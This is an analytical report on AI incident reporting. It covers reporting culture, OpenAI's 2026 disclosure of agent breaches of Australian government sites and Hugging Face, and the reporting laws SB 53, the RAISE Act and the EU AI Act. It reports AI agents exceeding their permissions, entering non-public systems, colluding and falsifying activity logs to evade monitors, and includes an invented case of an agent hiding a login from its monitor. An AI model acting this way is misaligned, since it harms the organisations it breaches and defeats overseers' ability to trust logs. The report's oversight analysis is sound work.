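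Blaming staff for errors may well make them more careful, but it also makes them hide more errors. As an invented example, suppose that without blame, staff make 100 errors a year and report 60, leaving 40 hidden. With blame, they make 80 and report 16, leaving 64 hidden. At that 20% reporting rate, blame would have to halve the number of errors, to 50, to leave only 40 hidden. This argument assumes that the company fixes what people report.

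The FAA's rules show that a regulator can protect reporters and still hold people responsible. The FAA waives the penalty but can still find that someone broke a rule, and the waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations. We can't tell from aviation how much the waiver increases reporting, because the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) also offers reporters confidentiality and an independent recipient.

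A company could similarly protect people who make honest mistakes and judge deliberate decisions separately. An engineer who overlooked an alert at 2 a.m. needs protection more than an executive who read a clear warning and put the launch first. A blameless review can describe the pressure the executive was under, but it should not replace the board's responsibility to judge such decisions.

### What an AI incident report should contain

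*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that reporting systems can reveal harms that regulators did not think to specify, and suggests asking for more documentation for more severe incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compare proposals for what a report should contain, from a European Commission template to proposals by the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

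| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Identification number and software version | How people used it, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted | Technical documents, such as model cards |
| The cause | A likely cause at first, with the root cause in a final report | Whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as misuse | Detailed categories from the start |
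| The impact | Harm to users | Harm to a wide range of groups, such as children or businesses | Severity, and also frequency and whether anyone can remedy the harm |

The Commission's approach seems the most realistic about causes, since people rarely know the root cause of an incident in the first days. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without guidance may produce uninformative answers. They also find that the Commission asks for the date of detection without defining it. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could arguably have given 27 June, when on-call staff found the message board, or 20 July, when responders connected the agents to the victim.

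These proposals mainly concern reports to authorities after something has gone wrong. An internal form should also work for run 143, which harmed nobody. It could ask for:

- what the person saw, in her own words, with the original log attached
- when it happened, when someone first noticed it and when she reported it, with each date marked as known, estimated or unknown
- the model version, its instructions, and the tools and permissions it had
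- how often she saw the behaviour, and in how many runs she looked for it
- what harm occurred, and what could plausibly have followed
- who else knows, and what they decided
- what she does not understand

AI agents could do some of the reporting themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents (2025)* proposes tools that would let agents collect information about incidents and file reports, because developers may not see the incidents their agents cause elsewhere. The proposal includes filters against floods of spurious reports. Agents that break rules together, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, may not report it, so ag reports should supplement, not replace, those from people and monitors.

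### Testing the channels

A company can test its reporting channels by sending invented reports through them. For example, a tester could write a realistic account of an AI agent opening files it does not need, submit it in the ordinary way, and record whether it reaches someone who could stop the work. The tester should also check how much of the content was lost along the way. A senior person outside the teams being tested should know about the exercise so that they can end it before anyone cancels a launch because of it.

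If 14 of 20 planted reports arrive, the 95% confidence interval for the channel's true success rate runs from 46% to 88%, so the company still doesn't know whether the channel is poor or fairly good. It can learn more by tracing where the other six stopped.

Planted reports can't show whether staff notice problems or dare to raise them, because a tester files the reports. To test whether evaluators notice problems, the company could slip a few odd transcripts into the batches they read. It should tell them about this beforehand and promise not to grade individuals on the results. An evaluator may still dismiss a real warning as a test.

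Drills are better for checking who has the authority to act. The organisers might page the on-call engineer at 3 a.m., tell her that an agent has reached the internet, and ask her to pause the run. She may discover that she lacks permission and that the only person who can give it is on a plane. OpenAI could use such a drill to test its plan to pause work when responders can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. However, a drill is a poor test of whether people would notice a problem, because they are told that something is wrong.

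The inspector general's method would also work at an AI company. Investigators could take a past incident, search the logs, chats and tickets for the first person who saw a sign of it, and follow the information forward. At each step they would note who received it, what that person did, and what that person left out when passing it on. To guard against hindsight bias, they should also trace some warnings that proved harmless. HHS OIG avoided much of this problem by starting with a random sample of patients instead of a list of known incidents, and a company could start with a random sample of transcripts.

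### From first observation to first decision

The time from first observation to first decision is a useful measure because it covers the whole route from the observer to the decision maker. It starts when a person first sees a warning sign and ends when a decision maker considers the sign and records a choice, which may be to continue. A ticket closed by anyone else does not count as a decision.

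Suppose a customer-service agent starts giving some customers other people's addresses.

| Time | Event | Hours since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | A contractor reading transcripts sees the agent quote a stranger's address | – |
| Tuesday, 16:00 | She reports it, after wondering whether it was a test account | 30 |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | The intake desk sends it to the data-quality team | 18 |
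| Friday, 15:00 | That team realises it is a safety matter and forwards it | 53 |
| Monday, 11:00 | The safety lead reproduces the fault and escalates it | 68 |
| Monday, 14:00 | The head of product cuts off the agent's access to customer records | 3 |

The total is 172 hours, or just over a week. A company that measured only how fast executives respond to escalated cases would record 3 hours, an excellent result. Starting the clock when the contractor filed her report would give 142 hours, which still omits the day she spent deciding whether to file it.

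The breakdown also shows that escalating the report sooner would have helped more than getting a faster answer from the head of product. An answer in one hour instead of three would have saved only 2 hours. If someone on weekend duty had picked up the report on Friday and escalated it within 4 hours, the company would have saved 64 hours, even if the head of product had still taken 3 hours to act. At one leaked address every 10 hours, that would have spared about six customers.

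Suppose an auditor finds that a monitor had flagged a similar exchange the previous Thursday at 10:00, and that nobody had read the alert. Counting from that alert, the delay was 268 hours. Both figures are worth recording because having someone read the alerts would shorten the first 96 hours, while better routing would shorten the rest.

The average time from warning to decision can be badly misleading if it leaves out warnings that are still waiting for one. Suppose a company traces ten warnings. Six led to decisions, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 days, and the other four are still waiting after a month. The average for the six decided cases is 2 days, but 40% of the warnings have had no decision. The company should report that percentage next to the average.

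Managers under pressure to improve the figure could decide every case within an hour by always choosing to continue. Staff could also record a date later than the real one for when they first noticed something. An auditor can check the dates against the logs and read a sample of the quick decisions to see whether the managers had looked at the evidence.

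## How does news of an incident reach the people outside who need it?

A company can handle its own staff's reports well and still leave outsiders uninformed. If its AI agent breaks into another organisation's server, that organisation may be the only one able to fix the weakness, but it may not know about the break-in. Laws set deadlines for some notices, but Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

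Suppose the coding agent from run 143 has used a real key to log in to a customer's server. Its developer has to make five choices:

- what triggers a notice, such as any unauthorised login or only one that did damage
- whom to address, such as the customer's security desk, its chief executive or a public authority
- how certain the facts must be before anyone writes
- what to put in the notice
- how to confirm that someone has read and understood it

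OpenAI faced all five in 2026, after one of its agents entered an Australian government website.

### Three delays in the Medicare incident

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and gained access to non-public parts of the agency's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

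A senator asked for the emails and text messages about the incident, and in November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of them in the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what. The dates below are Australian, which puts the breach on 19 June instead of 18 June.

| Delay | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before detection | 19 June: the agent enters the portal | 12 August: OpenAI's security team has documented it | 54 days |
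| Inside OpenAI | 12 August | 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days |
| Inside government | 10 September | About 19 September: the Prime Minister's office and national security bodies learn of it | 9 days |

OpenAI had documented the incident *by* 12 August, so the first delay may have been a little shorter and the second a little longer.

The longest delay came before detection, and it was probably the most expensive to shorten. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing for such reviews, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

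OpenAI could have avoided its internal delay with very little effort. If the company had written on 13 August and the government had moved at the pace it actually did, the Prime Minister's office would have known four weeks sooner. Perfect handling inside the government would have saved only nine days.

### What the government did with the email

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday. Services Australia's staff first saw it on Friday afternoon, about 36 hours later, though a daily check of the inbox should have found it sooner. They began validating the weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, 15 September. That day the agency also told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a digest of press reports.

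Much of this was ordinary, careful work. The email described a "security vulnerability", so the staff checked that it was real before alarming anyone, and their security chief told other technology executives about a "potential vulnerability". But a minister would have cared more that a foreign company's AI agent had entered a government system without being told to. OpenAI had already admitted this in the email, so the staff could have passed it on without testing the portal first.

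The prime minister's department (PM&C) reached a similar conclusion in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious cyber activity, but had not designed them to recognise a novel incident like this one. Because officials were unsure how novel it was, they did not consider its wider implications early. The word "vulnerability" seems to have made the problem look like one that technical staff could deal with alone, as "customer convenience" did at General Motors.

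### The wrong inbox

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this "unacceptable" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet judged both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate.

OpenAI's security team may have followed the custom of security researchers, who normally use this kind of address to report a weakness they find in someone's website. That is a partial defence, but the custom suits a stranger who happens to notice a weakness. OpenAI was reporting what its own agent had done inside a government system, and it should have expected the agency to have urgent questions.

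Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the incident. Altman may not have known about it, in which case the news had not reached the top of OpenAI either.

OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. Unless someone had acknowledged the email before then, OpenAI could not have known whether staff were working on it or had never opened it. The sender of an urgent notice can avoid this by asking a named person to reply within a day and phoning someone else if no reply comes.

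Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company would now make sure several parts of a government hear about an incident. That should help if each notice names the person OpenAI is asking to act and lists everyone else who received it.

### What four weeks of investigation bought

Kwon said OpenAI delayed speaking to the affected organisations because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Tilo's *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (2026) reports that the company had planned to give the agencies a detailed account after its investigation, but conceded that "we should have shared preliminary findings sooner".

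Even after the wait, the notice was incomplete. In its 10 September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. But in its 28 September statement, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have meant different kinds of credentials, but an agency that relied on the email could have decided that it didn't need to change its credentials.

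OpenAI named four affected agencies in September, and by the October hearing it had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five government websites. Outsiders disagreed about how to describe the incident. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) quotes Marles as saying that the agent "scaled the fence". According to The Record, Ciaran Martin, who once ran the UK's cybersecurity agency, thought nobody could yet say whether the episode was a hack. The Record had examined old versions of the portal and thought the agent might have done only what the site allowed. Its analysis came before OpenAI's fuller statement, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs by early October, so outsiders could not settle the question.

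On 12 August, OpenAI could have sent something like this: "One of our AI agents entered your Medicare statistics portal on 19 June without permission. It retrieved some files, and we do not yet know which. The weakness may still be there. Please ring this number today. We will write again on Friday, whether or not we know more."

This message gives the agency enough to start work. It also leaves out reassurance, the part of an early notice most likely to prove wrong. If OpenAI says it has found no evidence of some harm, it should also say how much of the evidence it has examined.

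### An attempt that fell below the threshold

OpenAI told the four agencies on different days, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). It told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September. It told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, after Albanese had made the Medicare breach public.

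OpenAI said the institute's case did not meet its thresholds for disclosure, because the agents' access seemed consistent with what any member of the public could do. The agents had also tried to get past the institute's access controls but failed.

Despite that reasoning, the failed attempt mattered because it was a sign of what the agent would do when it could not find an answer. According to the timeline drawn from the tabled documents, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute, then turned to the Medicare portal. With news of the attempt, the institute and other agencies with similar data could have checked their defences.

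A company can't send an urgent notice about every failed attempt. *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey, October 2026) cites one account of tens of thousands of similar incidents of misbehaviour by frontier companies' models. If there were 30,000 a year, outsiders would receive about 82 notices a day. It seems sensible for a company to phone an organisation on the day it learns that its agent got in, and to send each targeted organisation a weekly summary of failed attempts.

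Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's September statement did not set out its thresholds for notifying organisations, apart from the explanation it gave for the institute. Organisations that have heard nothing from OpenAI therefore can't tell whether its agents left them alone or did something that fell below the thresholds.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had already faced a much harder decision about whom to tell when it banned a ChatGPT account over violent content in June 2025. In February 2026, the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

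*The Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed the account, and that some had urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI said the content had not met its threshold for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

The warning had therefore reached the decision makers, who rejected it. They may have applied their rule correctly. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so in June 2025 it was probably not "imminent" in any ordinary sense. A threshold meant for emergencies gives staff no reason to report someone who seems dangerous but has no date in mind.

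Police might have been able to add to what OpenAI's staff knew from the conversations. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said that officers had been to the family's home before over mental health concerns, and had at one point taken guns away and later returned them. This looks like the kind of scattered knowledge that Turner found behind other disasters, although nobody can say whether a call from OpenAI to the police would have prevented the attack.

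### The privacy argument

OpenAI defended a high threshold for contacting the police partly on grounds of privacy, and argued that involving them too readily can distress young people and their families. People write violent fiction with chatbots and describe frightening thoughts they would never act on. If they expect the company to report such conversations, those who most need to talk to somebody may stop. A visit from armed officers can also cause serious harm.

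A hypothetical example strengthens this objection. Suppose reviewers find 10,000 accounts alarming in a year, and 4 of those accounts belong to people who will later attack someone. Under a strict threshold, the company reports 100 accounts to the police, including 1 of the 4. Under a looser one, it reports 1,000, including 3 of the 4. The looser threshold means reporting two more future attackers, but also 898 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 449 for each additional attacker.

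Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on what the police do next. Checking 449 names against records of gun ownership and earlier police visits is a small intrusion if it might prevent an attack, but 449 armed raids would be indefensible. These figures are invented, and little public data could replace them. Outsiders know about the Tumbler Ridge account only because of the shooting, and they don't know how many equally alarming accounts belonged to harmless people.

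After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria. It told the Canadian government that it could now refer a user even if they had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It also set up a direct contact with Canadian police and brought in experts on mental health and behaviour. It said it would have reported the June account under the new rules.

The company also found that the same person had opened a second account after the ban. A ban may not keep someone off the service, and it does not warn the people they might hurt.

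Before deciding whether to give the police a user's name, a company could describe the alarming account to an outside specialist in threat assessment, without identifying the user. It would go to the police only if the specialist thought the danger serious. The consultation would take a day or two, which is too slow for an emergency but would have fit within the eight months OpenAI had.

### Early and partial, or late and complete

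Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". He is almost certainly right about intrusions like the Medicare one.

Suppose a company suspects that its agents have entered the systems of 100 organisations, and it is right about 80 of them. If it notifies all 100 at once, 20 will investigate for nothing. If it first investigates for four weeks, it can rule out 15 of those 20. At three days of a security analyst's time per false alarm, waiting saves 45 days of work. But it also leaves the 80 affected organisations unaware for four more weeks, a total of 2,240 days during which anyone else could use the same weakness. In most cases probably nobody would, but 45 days of analysts' time is still a very small saving compared with that exposure.

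OpenAI had acted quickly in July, when it contacted Hugging Face on the day its responders found that company's credentials. The Medicare breach may have seemed less urgent because it was almost two months old when OpenAI found it. But an old breach can reveal a weakness that is still open. Services Australia's staff confirmed in September that this one was still open, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

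A company can have good reasons to wait before telling outsiders about an incident. An organisation that receives several mistaken notices may stop reading them. People also tend to remember the first version of a story, so a mistaken notice can do harm even after a correction. And if news of an unfixed weakness leaks, attackers may use it.

The last of these is mainly an argument against early *publication*. The tabled messages show that Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A company can avoid this by telling the affected organisation privately at once and agreeing on a publication date. If they can't agree, there should be a limit on how long the organisation can delay publication, since it may be more worried about embarrassment than about attackers.

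Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the Australian government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November but withheld the findings at that point.

The case for early notice is weaker when the notice is about a person. If OpenAI wrongly tells an agency that an AI agent entered the agency's website, the agency can check the claim itself and loses a few days of work. But most of the harm from wrongly telling the police that a teenager is planning a murder falls on the teenager, who may never learn what the company sent. It makes sense to require more evidence before reporting a person, though not evidence that an attack is imminent.

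OpenAI has since promised to notify any further Australian agencies "promptly and directly" with whatever information it has, and to send updates. "Promptly" could mean a day or a month, so a specific deadline would make the promise easier to check. OpenAI is also setting up a taskforce of independent Australian experts, whose proposals for better rules on reporting such incidents are due before the end of 2026.

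### OpenAI's public list

Private notices reach only the organisations that a company knows its agents have affected. Other organisations with the same weakness hear nothing, just as the other airlines' pilots heard nothing before TWA Flight 514 crashed. OpenAI now publishes a list of cases in which its agents misbehaved, which other developers and website owners can read. *Fortune* reported in mid-October that four new cases had brought the list to 19, most of them from May or June.

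The list is useful, but it is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, partly because OpenAI decides which cases to include. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. This may be consistent with the number of cases on the list, since one case can affect many organisations, but readers can't check.

Most of them were also four or five months old by the time the list reached 19 cases. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because OpenAI had to find the cases in a very large archive. To judge the rest of the delay, readers would need four dates for every case: when it happened, when OpenAI found it, when OpenAI told the people affected, and when OpenAI published it. For the Medicare breach, the public learned some of those dates only because a senator asked for the emails.

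## What does the law require companies to report, and through which channels?

OpenAI decided for itself when to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. The law now sets reporting deadlines for a narrow class of incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and European Union duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly cover reports to authorities, but California also requires a reporting channel inside the company.

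### Who must report in California, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so.

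In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. The list has probably grown since then, because newer models tend to use more computing power.

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a person is injured or dies as a result.
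- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

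A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the Cal OES form, the developer gives the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

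Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is harmed, so the law doesn't require companies to report most near misses. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

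### A reporting channel written into law

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an internal channel through which "covered employees" can report anonymously. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

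The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

These two rules address problems that company policies often leave unsolved. The monthly update lets an employee find out whether anyone is dealing with her report, so she can add evidence or take the report elsewhere. The quarterly rule gets the report to the board without relying on each layer of management to pass it on. It also makes it harder for directors to claim later that they did not know, a defence that failed at an early stage in the Blue Bell case.

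However, the channel is too slow to help if a release is a week away. An employee who reports a danger in early January might hear back in February, and the directors might not see the report until the end of March. SB 53 also doesn't specify who must receive the reports, whether that person can be in the reporter's chain of command, or how quickly the company has to investigate. A company could comply even if its investigator reports to the head of product.

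The protection from retaliation is stronger. Covered employees can take a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If the company dismisses one of them, she must first show that her report probably contributed. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court to block the retaliation while the case continues. An employee who gets a bad review six months after raising a concern would have a much stronger case under this rule than under a company policy that exempts "honest feedback".

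The Institute for Law & AI points out several gaps:

- It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team.
- Employees can use the internal channel if they act in good faith, but SB 53's protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause" for what they believe. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported worry might not be protected if her name gets out.
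- The labour authorities can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages.
- Contractors are not protected, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

An earlier version of the bill protected contractors. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments removed that protection, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made assessments of internal use confidential. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported critics' complaints that such changes had weakened the safeguards they wanted.

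The evaluator who noticed run 143 is probably a covered employee, but one odd test run is weak evidence of a danger to 50 people. She would have a better case if the company had published the claim that its agent "does not seek out credentials". SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if that claim formed part of the company's argument that the risk was low, she could report it as a possible violation. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, covered or not, from retaliation for reporting a suspected violation to the authorities.

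### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments signed the following spring brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident and the same size thresholds as California's law.

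The New York and California laws differ mainly in their deadlines. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's SB 53 gives 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define that term. A company that took a month to agree on what an odd event meant could therefore argue more easily in California that the reporting period had not yet started.

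Under New York's RAISE Act, reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must name three people the office can contact with questions. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million each. The act doesn't require an anonymous channel for staff, so an evaluator in New York would depend on her employer's policy and on other employment law.

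### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers of these models to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

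The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as including death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A single death therefore qualifies, as does serious damage worth far less than $1 billion.

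"Without undue delay" is vague, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes it more precise. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to, but Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces a provision that lets providers rely on such codes to demonstrate compliance. The deadlines for a first report run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

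| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This schedule suits an investigation better than a single deadline because the company can send what it knows and correct it later. California and New York allow amended reports but don't require them.

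The Commission has published a template for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The code also asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, giving risk assessors enough independence, and telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year. Other examples are anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people actually use. Regulatory documents rarely treat frequent use of a reporting channel as a good sign, but Stubben and Welch's findings support that view.

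Since November 2025, people have been able to report suspected breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office through an online whistleblower tool, anonymously if they wish. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the Act. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive protects contractors and former workers, whom SB 53 leaves out. But it covers only breaches of law, so an employee who thinks a lawful decision is dangerous may get no protection. It is also unlikely to help most staff at American companies, who work under American employment law.

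### The three regimes compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Injury, death or catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer that shows a higher catastrophic risk | The same | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
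| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Cal OES, or a suitable authority in an emergency | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
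| Internal channel | Anonymous, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors | None required by the act | Required by the whistleblower directive, with feedback within three months |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### One invented incident

Suppose a company develops a coding agent and never releases it, but its engineers in California and New York use it every day. On Monday 1 March 2027, the agent uses a real key to log in to a customer's server, then edits its activity log so that the company's monitor does not flag the login. An engineer finds the login and the edit on Thursday 4 March. On Monday 15 March, a safety committee concludes that the agent deceived the company and that this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

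In New York, the report is due on 7 March if the engineer's discovery was enough for a reasonable belief, and on 18 March if only the committee's decision counts. In California, it is due on 19 March or 30 March, depending on which of those two events counts as discovery. Under the European code, it would be due by 9 March if the AI Act covers the model and the company knew on 4 March that its model was responsible. Deadlines for the same incident can therefore be up to 23 days apart.

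The committee's conclusion matters more than any of these dates. If it had decided that hiding a login to one server does not make a catastrophe more likely, the company would have had nothing to report in either state. The company makes this judgement first, and officials may never learn that there was a question. Small changes to the story also change the answer:

| What the agent does | California and New York | EU, if the law covers the model |
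|---|---|---|
| Opens a file of keys and does nothing with them | No report | No report |
| Logs in to a customer's server openly and does $5 million of damage | No report | Probably a report |
| Logs in and falsifies its log | A report only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably a report, as a cybersecurity breach |
| Disrupts a hospital's systems so that a patient dies | A report, if the developer had lost control of the agent | A report |

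### Models that never reach the market

Companies' European reporting duties depend on whether the AI Act applies to a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported a gap in the law. The duties apply once a company places a model on the market, but OpenAI says an unreleased research model carried out most of the breach. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the relevant definition, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

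The gap may be narrower than it looks. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the breach, so OpenAI could have had a duty to report its role if Sol was already on the EU market. And a model that engineers use for their everyday work is arguably no longer a prototype. Recital 97, an introductory passage of the AI Act, exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. The invented agent writes code for the company's products, and the customer's server may hold personal data, so the company could fail both conditions.

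However, a recital only helps to interpret the law, and a company could reasonably argue that the law does not cover an unreleased model. Since companies may keep their most capable models internal for months, the Commission should settle this question before the next incident.

The American laws avoid this problem. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not anyone has released it, and their reporting forms include questions about internal use. In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually be read broadly to include internal use. SB 53 defines the word narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, but mentions internal use separately in the provisions meant to cover it. This is clearer than relying on a court to read "deploy" broadly.

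### Reports and enforcement so far

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially, but gives no count of reports received. The office must publish anonymised, combined figures every year from 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. A low number could mean that companies decided their incidents did not qualify.

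The Hugging Face breach was the first major test of SB 53. A Cal OES official told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to a September 2026 report by Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said OpenAI had no duty to report because nobody was hurt and because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, since SB 53 excludes deception only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, but the agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. Whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is debatable,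 but the law's wording gave Cal OES more room to ask for a report than the official's answer implied.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

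California's AI safety law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking this law by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

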